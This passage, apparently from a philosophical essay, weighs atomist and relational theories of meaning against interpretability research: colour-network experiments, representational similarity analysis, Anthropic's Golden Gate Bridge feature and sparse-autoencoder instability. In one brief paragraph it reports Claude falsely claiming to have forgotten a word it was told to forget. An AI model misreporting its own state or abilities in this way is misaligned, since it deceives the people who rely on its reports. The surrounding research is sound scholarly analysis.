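Laakso and Cottrell used 627 colour samples, each with a record of how much light it gave off at different wavelengths. They trained small networks to sort the samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, and presented the same samples in four encodings, which they compared to the sense organs of different species:

- The *real* encoding gave the light at 12 wavelengths as 12 numbers between 0 and 1.
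- The *binary* encoding wrote the same 12 readings as 96 zeros and ones.
- The *gaussian* encoding turned each reading into a bump of activity spread over five input units.
- The *sequential* encoding left out the light altogether and gave only the sample's serial number, from 001 to 627, with one input unit for each digit.

The serial number gives some information about colour, because the samples were in order of colour. The first 115 were red and the next 120 yellow. But it is still an odd way to present a colour, because samples 244 and 345 are equally close to sample 245. Each differs from it by one in a single digit.

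For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units from different random starting weights. Networks with the same encoding had very similar distances, with all correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks with the real, binary and gaussian encodings were above 0.8, while correlations with the sequential networks were somewhat lower.

The figure of 0.8 is less impressive than it looks because the distances between the samples were already similar in the inputs. The correlation was nearly 1 between the real and gaussian encodings and about 0.6 between each of these and the binary one, so these three "species" had closely related senses. The sequential encoding is a better test because its input distances were almost unrelated to those of the other three.

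A second experiment used only two encodings, a real one that now included all 61 wavelengths in the original data and a variant of the sequential one. The networks now had from 1 to 10 hidden units. Those with one or two failed to learn the task. Among those with 3 to 10, the average correlation between networks with the same encoding was 0.934 for both encodings. The average correlation between hidden distances and input distances was only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the hidden units had not simply copied the input.

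However, the correlation between the two encodings was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this is probably because they trained these networks for less time. In the first experiment, training could run for up to 10,000 passes through the data, and it stopped early only if the error had not improved for as many passes as it had taken to reach its lowest point. In the second, training could stop after 500 passes if the error had not fallen in the last 50.

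This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and they had also changed the encodings and the order of the samples. Networks with the same encoding agreed closely, which suggests that even with the shorter training they had settled on consistent arrangements, though these differed between encodings.

A low correlation can also exaggerate a difference, because distances can change while the network's behaviour stays the same, as with the stretched word vectors. If the first hidden unit of network A became twice as active and the output layer halved its weights for that unit, the outputs would not change, but the correlation between the old and new distances would be only 0.37.

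All the networks had also learned the same five labels. Any network that succeeds at this task has to keep samples with different labels apart in its hidden units, and this alone will tend to make the distances in two networks agree. Laakso and Cottrell claim only that individuals have similar representations when they agree on the categories. They show that networks with different numbers of units can have measurably similar relations among their states, which answers the objection that nobody could ever tell whether two networks have similar representations. The evidence that this similarity holds across very different inputs is mixed.

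### Whether similarity can replace sameness

Churchland called these experiments a decisive answer to the 1992 challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied that the experiments addressed a different question, and that similarity of meaning could not replace sameness of meaning anyway. They listed four tasks for a theory of meaning.

The meaning of a sentence determines when it is true. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. If "is dead" expressed only something similar to being dead, the sentence might be true while Nixon was only in a coma. This is a good objection to a theory that explains shared meaning by similarity alone. It is less of a problem for a theory that uses similarity only to compare inner states, because two colour networks whose hidden distances correlate at 0.9 can still put exactly the same samples in the category "red".

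An account of meaning also has to explain how word meanings combine into sentence meanings. Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity is lost in the process. "Cat" resembles "leopard" in "the leopard is on the mat", because both are felines. "Leopard" resembles "explosion" in "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because both are dangerous. But nothing in the sentence about the explosion resembles "cat".

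The example depends on changing the respect of comparison halfway, from being feline to being dangerous, which a fixed measure of distance does not allow. If a is within a distance ε of a′, and b is within ε of b′, then a + b is within 2ε of a′ + b′, so a system that combined meanings by adding vectors would keep small differences fairly small, at least in short phrases. It is doubtful that sentence meanings combine this smoothly, since a single "not" can reverse what a sentence says. The colour networks provide no evidence either way because they do not combine meanings.

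The objection about translation depends on the one about combination. A finite set of rules can translate infinitely many sentences only by working from their parts, so if similarity can be preserved when parts are combined, it can also be preserved in translation.

The remaining task is to explain what people do. Someone who wants a diamond, and believes that buying a certain ring is the only way to get one, will try to buy the ring. This explanation fails if the desire is for a diamond but the belief is about a zircon, however similar the stones are. The objection still holds, because close neighbours can have different effects, as "roofs" and "air conditioning" did in the toy layer.

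### Neural spaces and semantic spaces

The other half of the reply concerns what Laakso and Cottrell measured. The dimensions of a semantic space are properties, such as the width of a nose, while those of a neural space are the activity levels of individual neurons. Fodor and Lepore argue that even a perfect method for detecting similar neural states in two brains would not establish that those states have similar contents. Churchland would need a separate argument for that, and they find none.

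*Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, a supplement to a later critique of the method, gives a simple case. One person represents dogs as small in size and medium in speed, while another represents them as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. Dogs have the same position in both spaces, but the two people think of dogs differently.

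Laakso and Cottrell could reply that they compare distances among many items, not single positions, and that cats, lorries and sofas would presumably be arranged differently by size and speed than by usefulness and furriness. But this answers only the example. Their argument assumes Churchland's claim that closeness captures meaning, and their experiments do not support that assumption. The experiments show only that similarity of meaning can be measured if the claim is true. Laakso and Cottrell therefore still need an argument linking distance to content.

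Fodor and Lepore use the concept ROCK to object to Churchland's suggestion that spaces with different numbers of dimensions can be compared by finding a smaller space that both contain. Suppose one person's semantic space has only the dimensions hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light, and a second person's adds a dimension of animacy. Both give rocks the same position on the shared dimensions, but the second person thinks that rocks are much more animate than turtles. It would be strange to say that the two have similar concepts of a rock just because one space fits inside the other.

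This objection is convincing against the suggestion about shared subspaces, but much less so against the correlation method, which uses all the distances. The extra dimension would move rocks away from ordinary lifeless things and closer to animals, so the correlation between the two people's distances would fall, as long as the test items included some animals.

The NEBRASKA example is harder to answer. One person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. How many such differences can there be before their concepts of Nebraska stop being similar? People may also weigh the same property differently. One person may think it important for philosophers, but not for engineers, to be well read, and another may think the reverse. A researcher can still calculate a correlation in such cases, but the result depends on which items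 are compared, and the theory gives no rule for choosing them. The differential view of word meaning allows sameness of meaning to come in degrees, but it also needs a rule for choosing what to compare.

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that distances are enough to identify brain states. In their example, a certain pattern across a group of neurons has the function of making an animal flee. If those neurons were part of a larger brain, with their connections to each other intact, the same pattern might not have that effect, because its effects depend on which other neurons the group connects to. Fodor and Lepore add that they are not suggesting that content also depends on function. But anyone who thinks it does can use the example, like that of the refusal direction, to support a role-based account.

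### From colour networks to brains

Neuroscientists had a practical version of the same problem. A brain scanner records activity in small cubes of tissue, an electrode records single cells, and a computer model has artificial units. Nothing specifies which cube corresponds to which cell or unit. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed comparing tables of distances instead. The method is named after the paper and usually shortened to RSA.

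For each system, the researcher makes a table of how much its responses to each pair of stimuli differ. The RSA score is the correlation between two such tables. Researchers often measure difference with something other than straight-line distance, and many correlate only the rank order of the entries. Tables can also come from sources other than brains or networks. *Introduction to representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, 2015) includes tables based on people's judgements of how different things look and on pixel-by-pixel comparisons of images.

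The same talk lists Laakso and Cottrell among the method's forerunners, though the method had other sources. *Representational maps in the brain*, a review, cites earlier psychological studies that matched similarities between stimuli with similarities between internal representations. It also describes an influential study in which Kriegeskorte and coworkers showed images of animate and inanimate things to humans and monkeys. They compared the two species using tables built from brain scans of the humans and recordings of the monkeys' neurons.

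Even a correct table can produce a misleading score if its diagonal is included. Every item has a distance of zero from itself, so the diagonal of a full table contains only zeros. Including these zeros for networks A and B would raise the correlation from 0.82 to 0.97 without any change in the networks. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) warns researchers about how they treat the diagonal. This mistake is easy to correct, but the choice of stimuli is a more serious difficulty.

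### High scores from a single pixel

By the mid-2010s, several groups had reported that networks trained to classify photographs had RSA scores suggesting a close resemblance to the visual areas of human and monkey brains. Some inferred that the networks and the brains process images in similar ways. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) set out to show that this inference is unreliable.

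They began with points on a plane and two systems. One system's responses depend on the straight-line distance between points, and the other's depend on the angle between them as seen from the origin. If the points form one cluster around (1, 8) and another around (8, 1), the clusters are far apart by both measures, and the two systems produce similar tables. If the clusters are around (1, 1) and (8, 8), their centres are the same distance apart as before but lie in the same direction from the origin. The tables no longer match, although neither system has changed.

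Dujmović and colleagues call it a *mimic effect* when systems that work differently produce similar tables, and a *modulation effect* when the score depends on the choice of stimuli.

Their next study used networks that classify photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and ships. One network was trained on ordinary photographs. Others were trained on copies with one altered pixel, whose location revealed the category. For example, it was in one place in every picture of a dog and in another place in every picture of a ship. These networks classified the pictures perfectly when the pixel was present but did no better than chance without it. The network trained on ordinary photographs performed equally well with or without the pixel, so it was relying on something else.

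In one set of pictures, the researchers had placed the pixels so that categories the ordinary network represented as far apart also had pixels far apart on the image. The RSA score between the ordinary network and a network trained on these pictures was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixels' locations did not follow the ordinary network's distances. It was also low for every pixel network when the test pictures did not contain the pixel.

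The result also held when networks were compared with brains. The researchers used recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images, and positioned a small white patch on each image according to the distances between categories in the monkeys' neural responses. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' responses as well as a network trained on photographs did.

Dujmović and colleagues ran another study to address the possible objection that nobody would design a real set of photographs this way. They positioned the pixels according to the ordinary hierarchy of the categories instead of brain data. Pixels for living things were closer to each other than to those for lifeless things, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. The resulting networks matched human brain responses as well as a network trained on photographs did, while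 networks with randomly placed pixels scored lower.

Real photographs could easily have the same structure. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three. A system that uses only texture could then produce much the same table as one that uses only shape. Dujmović and colleagues do not claim to have found such a confound behind any published score. They recommend testing systems on more varied stimuli, running experiments that change one property at a time, and describing a high score as similarity in the geometry of the responses, without claiming that the representations are similar. The same caution applies to scores of this kind for today's large language models.

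For an atomist, the pixel networks are a clear case of different contents with similar distances. In a pixel network, the state that a picture of a dog produces depends on a pixel in a certain place, while in the ordinary network it depends on what dogs look like. Someone who thinks content consists entirely in distances seems committed to saying the two states represent the same thing, at least for pictures with the pixel.

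A defender of the relational account could reply that we should test more inputs. Pictures without the pixel reveal the difference between the networks, just as animals among the test items would reveal the unusual concept of a rock. This reply is reasonable, but it makes similarity of content depend on how the two systems respond to a very large range of possible inputs, of which any experiment tests only a few. It also leaves open which inputs should count. A role-based account can explain the difference more directly, because a state's role includes what leads to it, and different properties of the picture lead to the states in these two networks.

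## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

The strongest evidence for atomism is a result from May 2024. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction inside its Claude 3 Sonnet model that was strongly active only when the input referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised its activity, the model talked about the bridge whatever the question. They could label this direction and test the label without knowing what any other direction meant.

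### Finding one direction among millions

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that Anthropic released in March 2024 and has since replaced. Researchers had mostly tried sparse autoencoders on much smaller models. Templeton and colleagues trained three of them on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million elements. On average, fewer than 300 elements were active on any one token (a word or word fragment), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors. About 65% of the elements in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million working elements.

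To look for a particular concept, the researchers usually gave the model a short prompt and listed the features that the prompt activated most. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature was the one now known as the bridge feature. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. So the bridge feature is only one part of the model's state when it processes the bridge's name.

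### What activates the feature

The researchers had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 cases in which the feature was active. It judged all the strong activations highly consistent with the label. The feature also activated, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations without choosing between them. The strength may express how confident the model is or how central an example is, the autoencoder may have separated the features badly, or directions that are not quite perpendicular may be interfering with each other. Interference would be noise around an atomic meaning, whereas strength that expresses confidence or centrality would make resemblance to other landmarks part of how the feature works.

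These ratings show that the bridge is present when the feature is strongly active, but not that the feature is active whenever the bridge is present. Templeton and colleagues found the second claim hard to test at scale. As a basic check, they measured feature activity on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after deleting any English in brackets. In every example they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activity of all the features.

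The feature also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Many features respond to pictures in general, so the researchers excluded those that were also active on a photograph of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature ranked first among the remaining features.

The feature responds to Greek and Chinese sentences about the bridge and to photographs of it. These inputs have almost nothing in common except the bridge, so the feature can't be a detector for a string of letters. It is close to what Fodor's informational atomism requires, which is a single item that covaries with one thing in the world however that thing is presented.

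### What the feature changes

A feature could respond reliably to the bridge and have no effect on anything the model does. To test for effects, Templeton and colleagues split each activation vector x into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the error it leaves. They replaced the coefficient zᵢ of one element with a chosen value c, left everything else as it was, and ran the later layers on the result. Because the reconstruction is a sum, this amounts to

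x′ = x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

which moves the vector along one direction only. They did this at every token.

When the bridge feature was held at ten times its highest observed value, the model began its answer to a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic let the public use the altered model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended spending ten dollars to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge. Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it to name a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", and the reason it gave was the bird's orange colour and suspension cables.

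The researchers labeled the feature based on what activates it, then steered the model on inputs where the feature was inactive. The steering result therefore confirmed a prediction based on the label. Anthropic concludes that such features are probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world.

Another feature is a better example than the bridge feature because its label is less obvious. The label "error in code" describes both what activates this feature and what it does. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English directions. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. When the researchers raised its activation on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they lowered its activation on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would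 have produced without the bug.

Two other observations fit atomism less well. The first is that steering usually had interesting effects only when the feature was set to values outside the range it reaches on its own, though values around a hundred times its maximum produced nonsense. Templeton and colleagues suspect that out-of-range values are needed because a feature is normally active together with related features, while steering changes only one. If so, the ordinary effect of reading about the bridge comes from a group of features and not from the bridge feature alone.

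A feature's activity is a poor predictor of its effect on the model's output. For two prompts, the researchers switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much the model's preferred next word changed. The correlation between activity and effect was only 0.12.

Both the atomistic and relational accounts can explain the pelican's suspension cables. An atomist can say that the direction means the bridge, that the later layers contain facts about the bridge, and that those facts are no more part of the direction's meaning than facts about milk are part of the concept COW. A relationalist can reply that nobody would have kept the label if amplifying the feature never led to cables, tolls or San Francisco.

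### How well labels predict

Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge feature partly because it was easy to interpret. Later work found that labels are generally less reliable than this example suggests. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 concepts from the labels of dictionary elements for two of Google's Gemma 2 models and compared those elements with simpler methods.

The detection score is the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

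| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary element, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary element, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

*Difference in means* takes the average activation vector for examples with the concept and subtracts the average for examples without it. *Prompting* means asking a language model whether the concept is present or, for steering, instructing the model to include it in its output.

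The lowest nonzero overall score is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six steered responses was acceptable on all three counts. Detection was much better when Wu and colleagues chose the element using labelled examples, which suggests that the dictionary often contained a better element for the concept than the one with the matching label. They accept that poor labels explain part of the result. The detection test is also fairly easy, since a method that only counts words does almost as well as the best dictionary elements.

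The table also shows that choosing elements that detect a concept better did not improve steering. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, was the worst at steering of the methods shown. A label can therefore be right about what a direction responds to but wrong about what it causes, or the reverse. The bridge feature is a favourable case because the two agree so well.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated how well the dictionaries can steer. They matched elements to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of relying on labels written by a language model. They kept the 50 best matches among elements that also passed a test of their effect on outputs, and tuned the steering strength for each one. Steering then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains few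 parameters, but still worse than prompting. This is good evidence that some of the failure was due to the labels rather than the directions. But because the result covers only the 50 best matches, it is weak evidence about a typical element.

Templeton and colleagues had compared dictionary features for seven concepts with steering vectors built from one or two examples each. The vectors worked as well as the features for two concepts and failed for the other five. Templeton and colleagues warned that simpler methods might perform as well with more data, and in AxBench, where each concept had 144 training examples, difference in means outperformed the dictionary features.

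The remaining advantage is that nobody has to think of the concept first. When Templeton and colleagues told Claude to forget a word, it claimed to have forgotten it, which a model of this kind cannot do. One of the features active just before the answer was for internal conflict. When they held that feature at twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Few people would have thought to collect examples of internal conflict to study this behaviour.

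### The strong feature hypothesis

The bridge feature supports the modest claim that a model represents some concepts as directions. The *strong feature hypothesis* goes much further. It combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If this were true, a large enough dictionary would completely describe the model, and someone could check the model's safety by listing all its features and confirming that none is dangerous.

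Few researchers would defend the whole hypothesis, but much research practice depends on something like it. Anyone who grades features one at a time by reading the passages that activate them assumes that each feature has a meaning that can be found that way. Critics, including some who work on sparse autoencoders, doubt this for several reasons.

A direction may have a role in a computation without standing for anything in the input. For example, a program that repeats a step five times has to keep count. If a network did the same, a direction might carry the count and matter a great deal, but no collection of passages would reveal its purpose to someone who didn't already understand the procedure.

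A feature's role can also vary with context. In small language models, some features encode whether a noun is singular or plural when the model has to choose a matching verb. But these features activate most strongly on passages that suggest narrower meanings, so a label based on those passages would miss the features' role in choosing the verb.

Some knowledge may not be in any feature. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations favoured it. No part of the system needs to contain the reason, so a complete list of AlphaZero's features could leave it out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge *tacit*.

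Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Their main explanation was that the dictionary may have been too small. They also note that a model can specify New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state", without a separate feature for it. If Sonnet represents boroughs in this way, a bigger dictionary could eventually contain an element for each borough but describe the model less accurately. Similarly, a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately needs six directions, but a large dictionary might list all nine combinations.

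The loop counter and the chess example show only that such cases are possible, not that they are common in language models. These objections are reasons not to infer from a few million clear cases that everything in the model is like them, but they don't cast doubt on the label on the bridge feature.

### Neighbours with related meanings

Templeton and colleagues also measured the cosines between the directions in their dictionaries. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park at the bridge's southern end, were close to the bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and a county near San Francisco were somewhat further away, and those for tourist destinations such as the Isle of Skye were further still. Anthropic's summary for the general public also lists the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, the Hitchcock film set in San Francisco, among the nearby features.

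Nearby features can be related mainly by a shared word rather than by subject matter. Most clusters around a feature for immunology concerned diseases, organs or vaccines, but one on the edge concerned legal and social immunity. The researchers explored only a few neighbourhoods in detail and describe the match between distance and relatedness as rough.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, compared relations between directions with human judgements. They used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, with an average of 24 ratings per word on each scale. For each of the 32 scales they kept, they built a direction in the model by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". They also made a vector for each of the 360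 words from the activation vectors that four short prompts produced.

In two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, a word's position along the direction for each scale correlated with its human ratings, with correlations from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. The angles between directions also matched the survey. For example, people who rated a word as beautiful tended to rate it as soft, and the directions for those two scales had a high cosine similarity. The three most important dimensions accounted for more than 45% of the variance of the 32 directions in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with about 9% for any three dimensions if the directions had been perpendicular. Two Qwen models gave similar results.

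These directions come from opposites that the researchers chose, not from a sparse autoencoder. Most of the scales are broad and many are evaluative, so their overlap is unsurprising. The study therefore does not establish that the angles between millions of specific features, such as those for the bridge and Alcatraz, are equally meaningful.

Kozlowski and Boutyline then steered along one direction and measured the effect on the others. Only at the word being rated, they added a vector 0.33 times as long as the activation vector. They then compared the model's probabilities for two opposite answers, such as "soft" and "hard". For instance, steering "piano" toward "beautiful" tended to make the model rate it as softer. The side effects were roughly proportional to the cosine between the steered direction and the measured one. Both the side effects and the intended effect were much weaker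 in the large model.

Some of this follows from the geometry. Let f be the direction they add and g the direction along which later layers read softness, both of length 1. The reading along g then changes by

0.33 ‖w‖ (f · g)

With a cosine of 0.3, this is about 0.1 times the length of w, compared with 0.33 along f itself. Any model that reads properties using dot products will have side effects in this proportion. The experiment also shows that the model's answers depend on these directions in roughly this way, so the overlaps affect its behaviour. But two directions with independently fixed meanings would affect each other just as much if they were at the same angle.

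### Do the neighbours fix the meaning?

An atomist will say that the neighbourhood reflects meanings the features already have. People write about the bridge and Alcatraz in the same guidebooks, so training places the two features' directions close together, but the bridge feature means the bridge because of its link to the bridge. On the relational account, being near the features for Alcatraz and San Francisco is part of what makes it a bridge feature.

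Distance alone probably doesn't fix meaning, because stretching a layer can change the angles between directions without changing the model's outputs, as with the word vectors and the colour networks. The relational account is more plausible if it appeals to what the features do together.

That version could be tested by training two models on the same text, except that in one of them every passage about Alcatraz, the Presidio and the other neighbours places them in Boston. Sentences about the bridge alone would stay the same. Deleting the Alcatraz element from the dictionary would not be enough, because the dictionary is a separate network and the model would be unaffected. An atomist would expect the bridge feature to respond to the same inputs in both models and to have the same effects on questions that don't involve its neighbours. Differences on those questions would favour the relational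 account if they were larger than the differences between two runs on identical text. An atomist could still reply, as with *mutton*, that the neighbours had only influenced how the feature acquired its meaning.

An easier test, which avoids that reply, uses a finished model. Researchers could hold the features for San Francisco, Alcatraz and suspension bridges at zero while raising the bridge feature, and see whether the model still talks about the bridge and describes it correctly. If it does, the direction has its effect without those related features. If the answers become vague or turn to another landmark, the effect depends on what else is active. The same experiment would test Templeton and colleagues' suspicion about why steering a single feature takes such extreme values.

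## Dictionaries that change with size and training run

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder must choose a dictionary size and a random seed. Neither choice changes the language model, so if the dictionary's elements are units of the model, as the bridge feature seemed to be, different choices should give much the same elements, or at worst a longer or shorter list of them. In practice the elements change a good deal, so many of them may be products of the method.

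### What happens as a dictionary grows

*Feature splitting* replaces one general element with several specific ones. For example, an element for words that start with L may split into one for capital L and one for lowercase l. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give this example in *A is for Absorption* and regard such splits as fairly harmless, because an analyst can easily recognize both elements.

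*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of several sizes on a tiny model that writes children's stories. In the 300-element dictionary, one element responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and women's names such as "Lily". In the 1,000-element dictionary, the label "female words" still seemed to fit the corresponding element, but that element no longer responded to "Lily" because a new element responded to that name alone.

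Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect, traced a case in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One element responded to words starting with S but not to "short", although the model can spell "short" and a probe could read its first letter from the activation vector. A different element responded to "short", and its direction overlapped slightly with the probe's "starts with S" direction. Switching this element off strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the overlap from the element's direction, switching it off had almost no effect. The model therefore still represented that "short" starts with S, but the dictionary had stored this information under "short". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of dictionaries they tested.

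They also produced absorption in simulated data, where each input was a sum of perpendicular feature directions. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. Absorption can therefore happen even if the linear representation hypothesis is entirely true of a model.

*Feature composition* merges features that have nothing to do with each other, such as a colour and a shape, into a single element.

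### Two colours and two shapes

A small calculation shows why this happens. Suppose a layer represents blue, red, square and circle by four perpendicular vectors of length 1. Some inputs contain only a colour or only a shape, and others contain both. A blue square produces the activation vector blue + square. As in most sparse autoencoders, coefficients can't be negative.

If the dictionary has room for four elements, choosing blue, red, square and circle reconstructs every input exactly with the smallest sparsity penalty. A blue square then has a coefficient of 1 for "blue" and 1 for "square", so its penalty is 2λ.

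If there is room for eight, the dictionary can also have an element for each combination. The "blue square" element must have length 1, so it is (blue + square)/√2, and a single coefficient of √2 is enough:

√2 × (blue + square)/√2 = blue + square

The penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ. Many newer autoencoders, called *TopK*, have no such penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients for each input. In these, the combined element frees one of the k places.

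Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either. But in the larger dictionary the "blue" element is now active only when the input mentions no shape, and an accurate label would have to include that condition. The same arithmetic applies to absorption, with "short" in place of "blue square".

The right label for "blue" thus depends on which other elements are in the dictionary. The network is the same in both cases, and the dependence is between entries in an analyst's list, so it does not by itself support a relational account of meaning in the network. Unstable dictionaries count against atomism about the model only if the instability arises because the model has no definite features to find.

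### Stitching dictionaries together and taking them apart

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether dictionaries are complete by moving elements from one into another, a method it calls *stitching*. It uses eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, with between 768 and 98,304 elements, and two for Gemma 2 2B. In one comparison, the elements of the 1,536-element dictionary were added one at a time to the 768-element dictionary. Elements whose cosine similarity with every existing element was below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error,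 so they contributed new information. Elements more similar than that to an existing element tended to increase the error because the dictionary then counted the same information twice, so they were useful only as replacements for the elements they resembled.

By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 elements were new. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary had no similar element. An atomist can easily accept this result, since a small dictionary can leave features out without being wrong about the ones it includes.

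The results of the atomicity test are harder to reconcile with atomism. Leask and colleagues took the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary and trained another sparse autoencoder on them, as if they were activation vectors. This *meta-dictionary* had 2,304 elements and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein as a sum of elements for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. For the Android operating system, it combined elements for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

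To check that such breakdowns made sense, they showed a language model the descriptions of the parts and asked which of five original elements the parts came from. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong answers were random elements, so the test was not very demanding. The parts also accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remainder could easily include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

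The meta-dictionary's elements closely resembled those of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. This is good evidence that large dictionaries partly recombine what small ones list separately, as in the example of the blue square. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is correct and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. Grindrod declines to rely on their conclusion because the study covered "just two SAEs". The study actually covered ten SAEs, but they came from only two models, neither of them large.

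### Are parts of a direction parts of a meaning?

The breakdown of "Einstein" might suggest that words in a language model get their meanings by combining features, which Grindrod calls the *feature composition view*. On this view, a model processing the sentence "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday" might remove *ferocious* and *large* from its vector for "lion" and add *cuddly*.

Grindrod finds the view implausible. As with the paper strips, the parts that rebuild a vector need not be parts of its meaning. Likewise, the meta-dictionary shows only that some directions are roughly sums of others.

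The elements in a random sample from Gemma 2 2B, like those active on "growing", do not look like basic meanings. They included ones for a keyword in computer code, video compression standards and pilots' credentials. A dictionary with tens of millions of elements has more entries than the language has words, so nothing in its training favours a small stock of basic meanings. But Grindrod allows that features might rescue part of the older project of breaking word meanings down into basic ones. Features contribute to a word's meaning by degrees. Philosophers assumed that a basic meaning is either part of a word's meaning or not, which may be why they have found few convincing definitions beyond "bachelor" and "vixen".

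Degrees of strength make another old difficulty worse, which Fodor called the *residuum problem*. Being red entails being coloured, so a decompositional account might say that "red" means *coloured* plus whatever separates red from the other colours. It should then be possible to remove *coloured* and keep the remainder. But anything that has the remainder is already coloured, so the remainder picks out red things by itself and *coloured* is redundant. Fodor thought that no possible meaning corresponds to the remainder. With features, one can also ask what "king" would mean with its *royal* component at half strength. Grindrod leaves the problem open.

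Subtraction is always defined in a vector space. If r is the direction for "red" and c the direction for "coloured", then r − (r · c)c is the part of r perpendicular to c, and one can steer a model with it like any other vector. So some vector operations may have no counterpart among meanings. A defender of composition could answer that half strength means less relevance, as when someone calls Elvis the king of rock and roll. This works reasonably well for "king" but doesn't explain what the remainder of "red" means.

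Having rejected composition, Grindrod has to choose between atomism and holism. A flat list of labelled directions is atomistic, but only in how researchers write it. Grindrod's holistic alternative adds features to the network of words in the differential view of meaning.

This requires features to be countable, because a network must have separate nodes but directions form a continuum. In the toy layer with "salt" at (1, 0) and "air conditioning" at (0.6, 0.8), the direction halfway between them is about (0.89, 0.45), with infinitely many others on either side. Grindrod replies that nobody expects to find a meaning halfway between salt and air conditioning, so the meaningful directions are probably separate points.

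That is plausible for salt and air conditioning, but it does not settle how many nodes there are. We can count the elements of a dictionary of any size, and an element's nearest neighbours depend on which dictionary supplies the nodes. The holist, like the atomist, therefore needs a reason to think that the model has certain features regardless of which dictionary an analyst trains.

### The same data with a different seed

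Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders of the same size on the same activation vectors in the same order, changing only the random seed.

The elements of a dictionary have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up across dictionaries. Each element has a direction for rebuilding activation vectors and an *encoder* vector for computing its coefficient. They used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine, once for the directions and once for the encoder vectors. They counted an element as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

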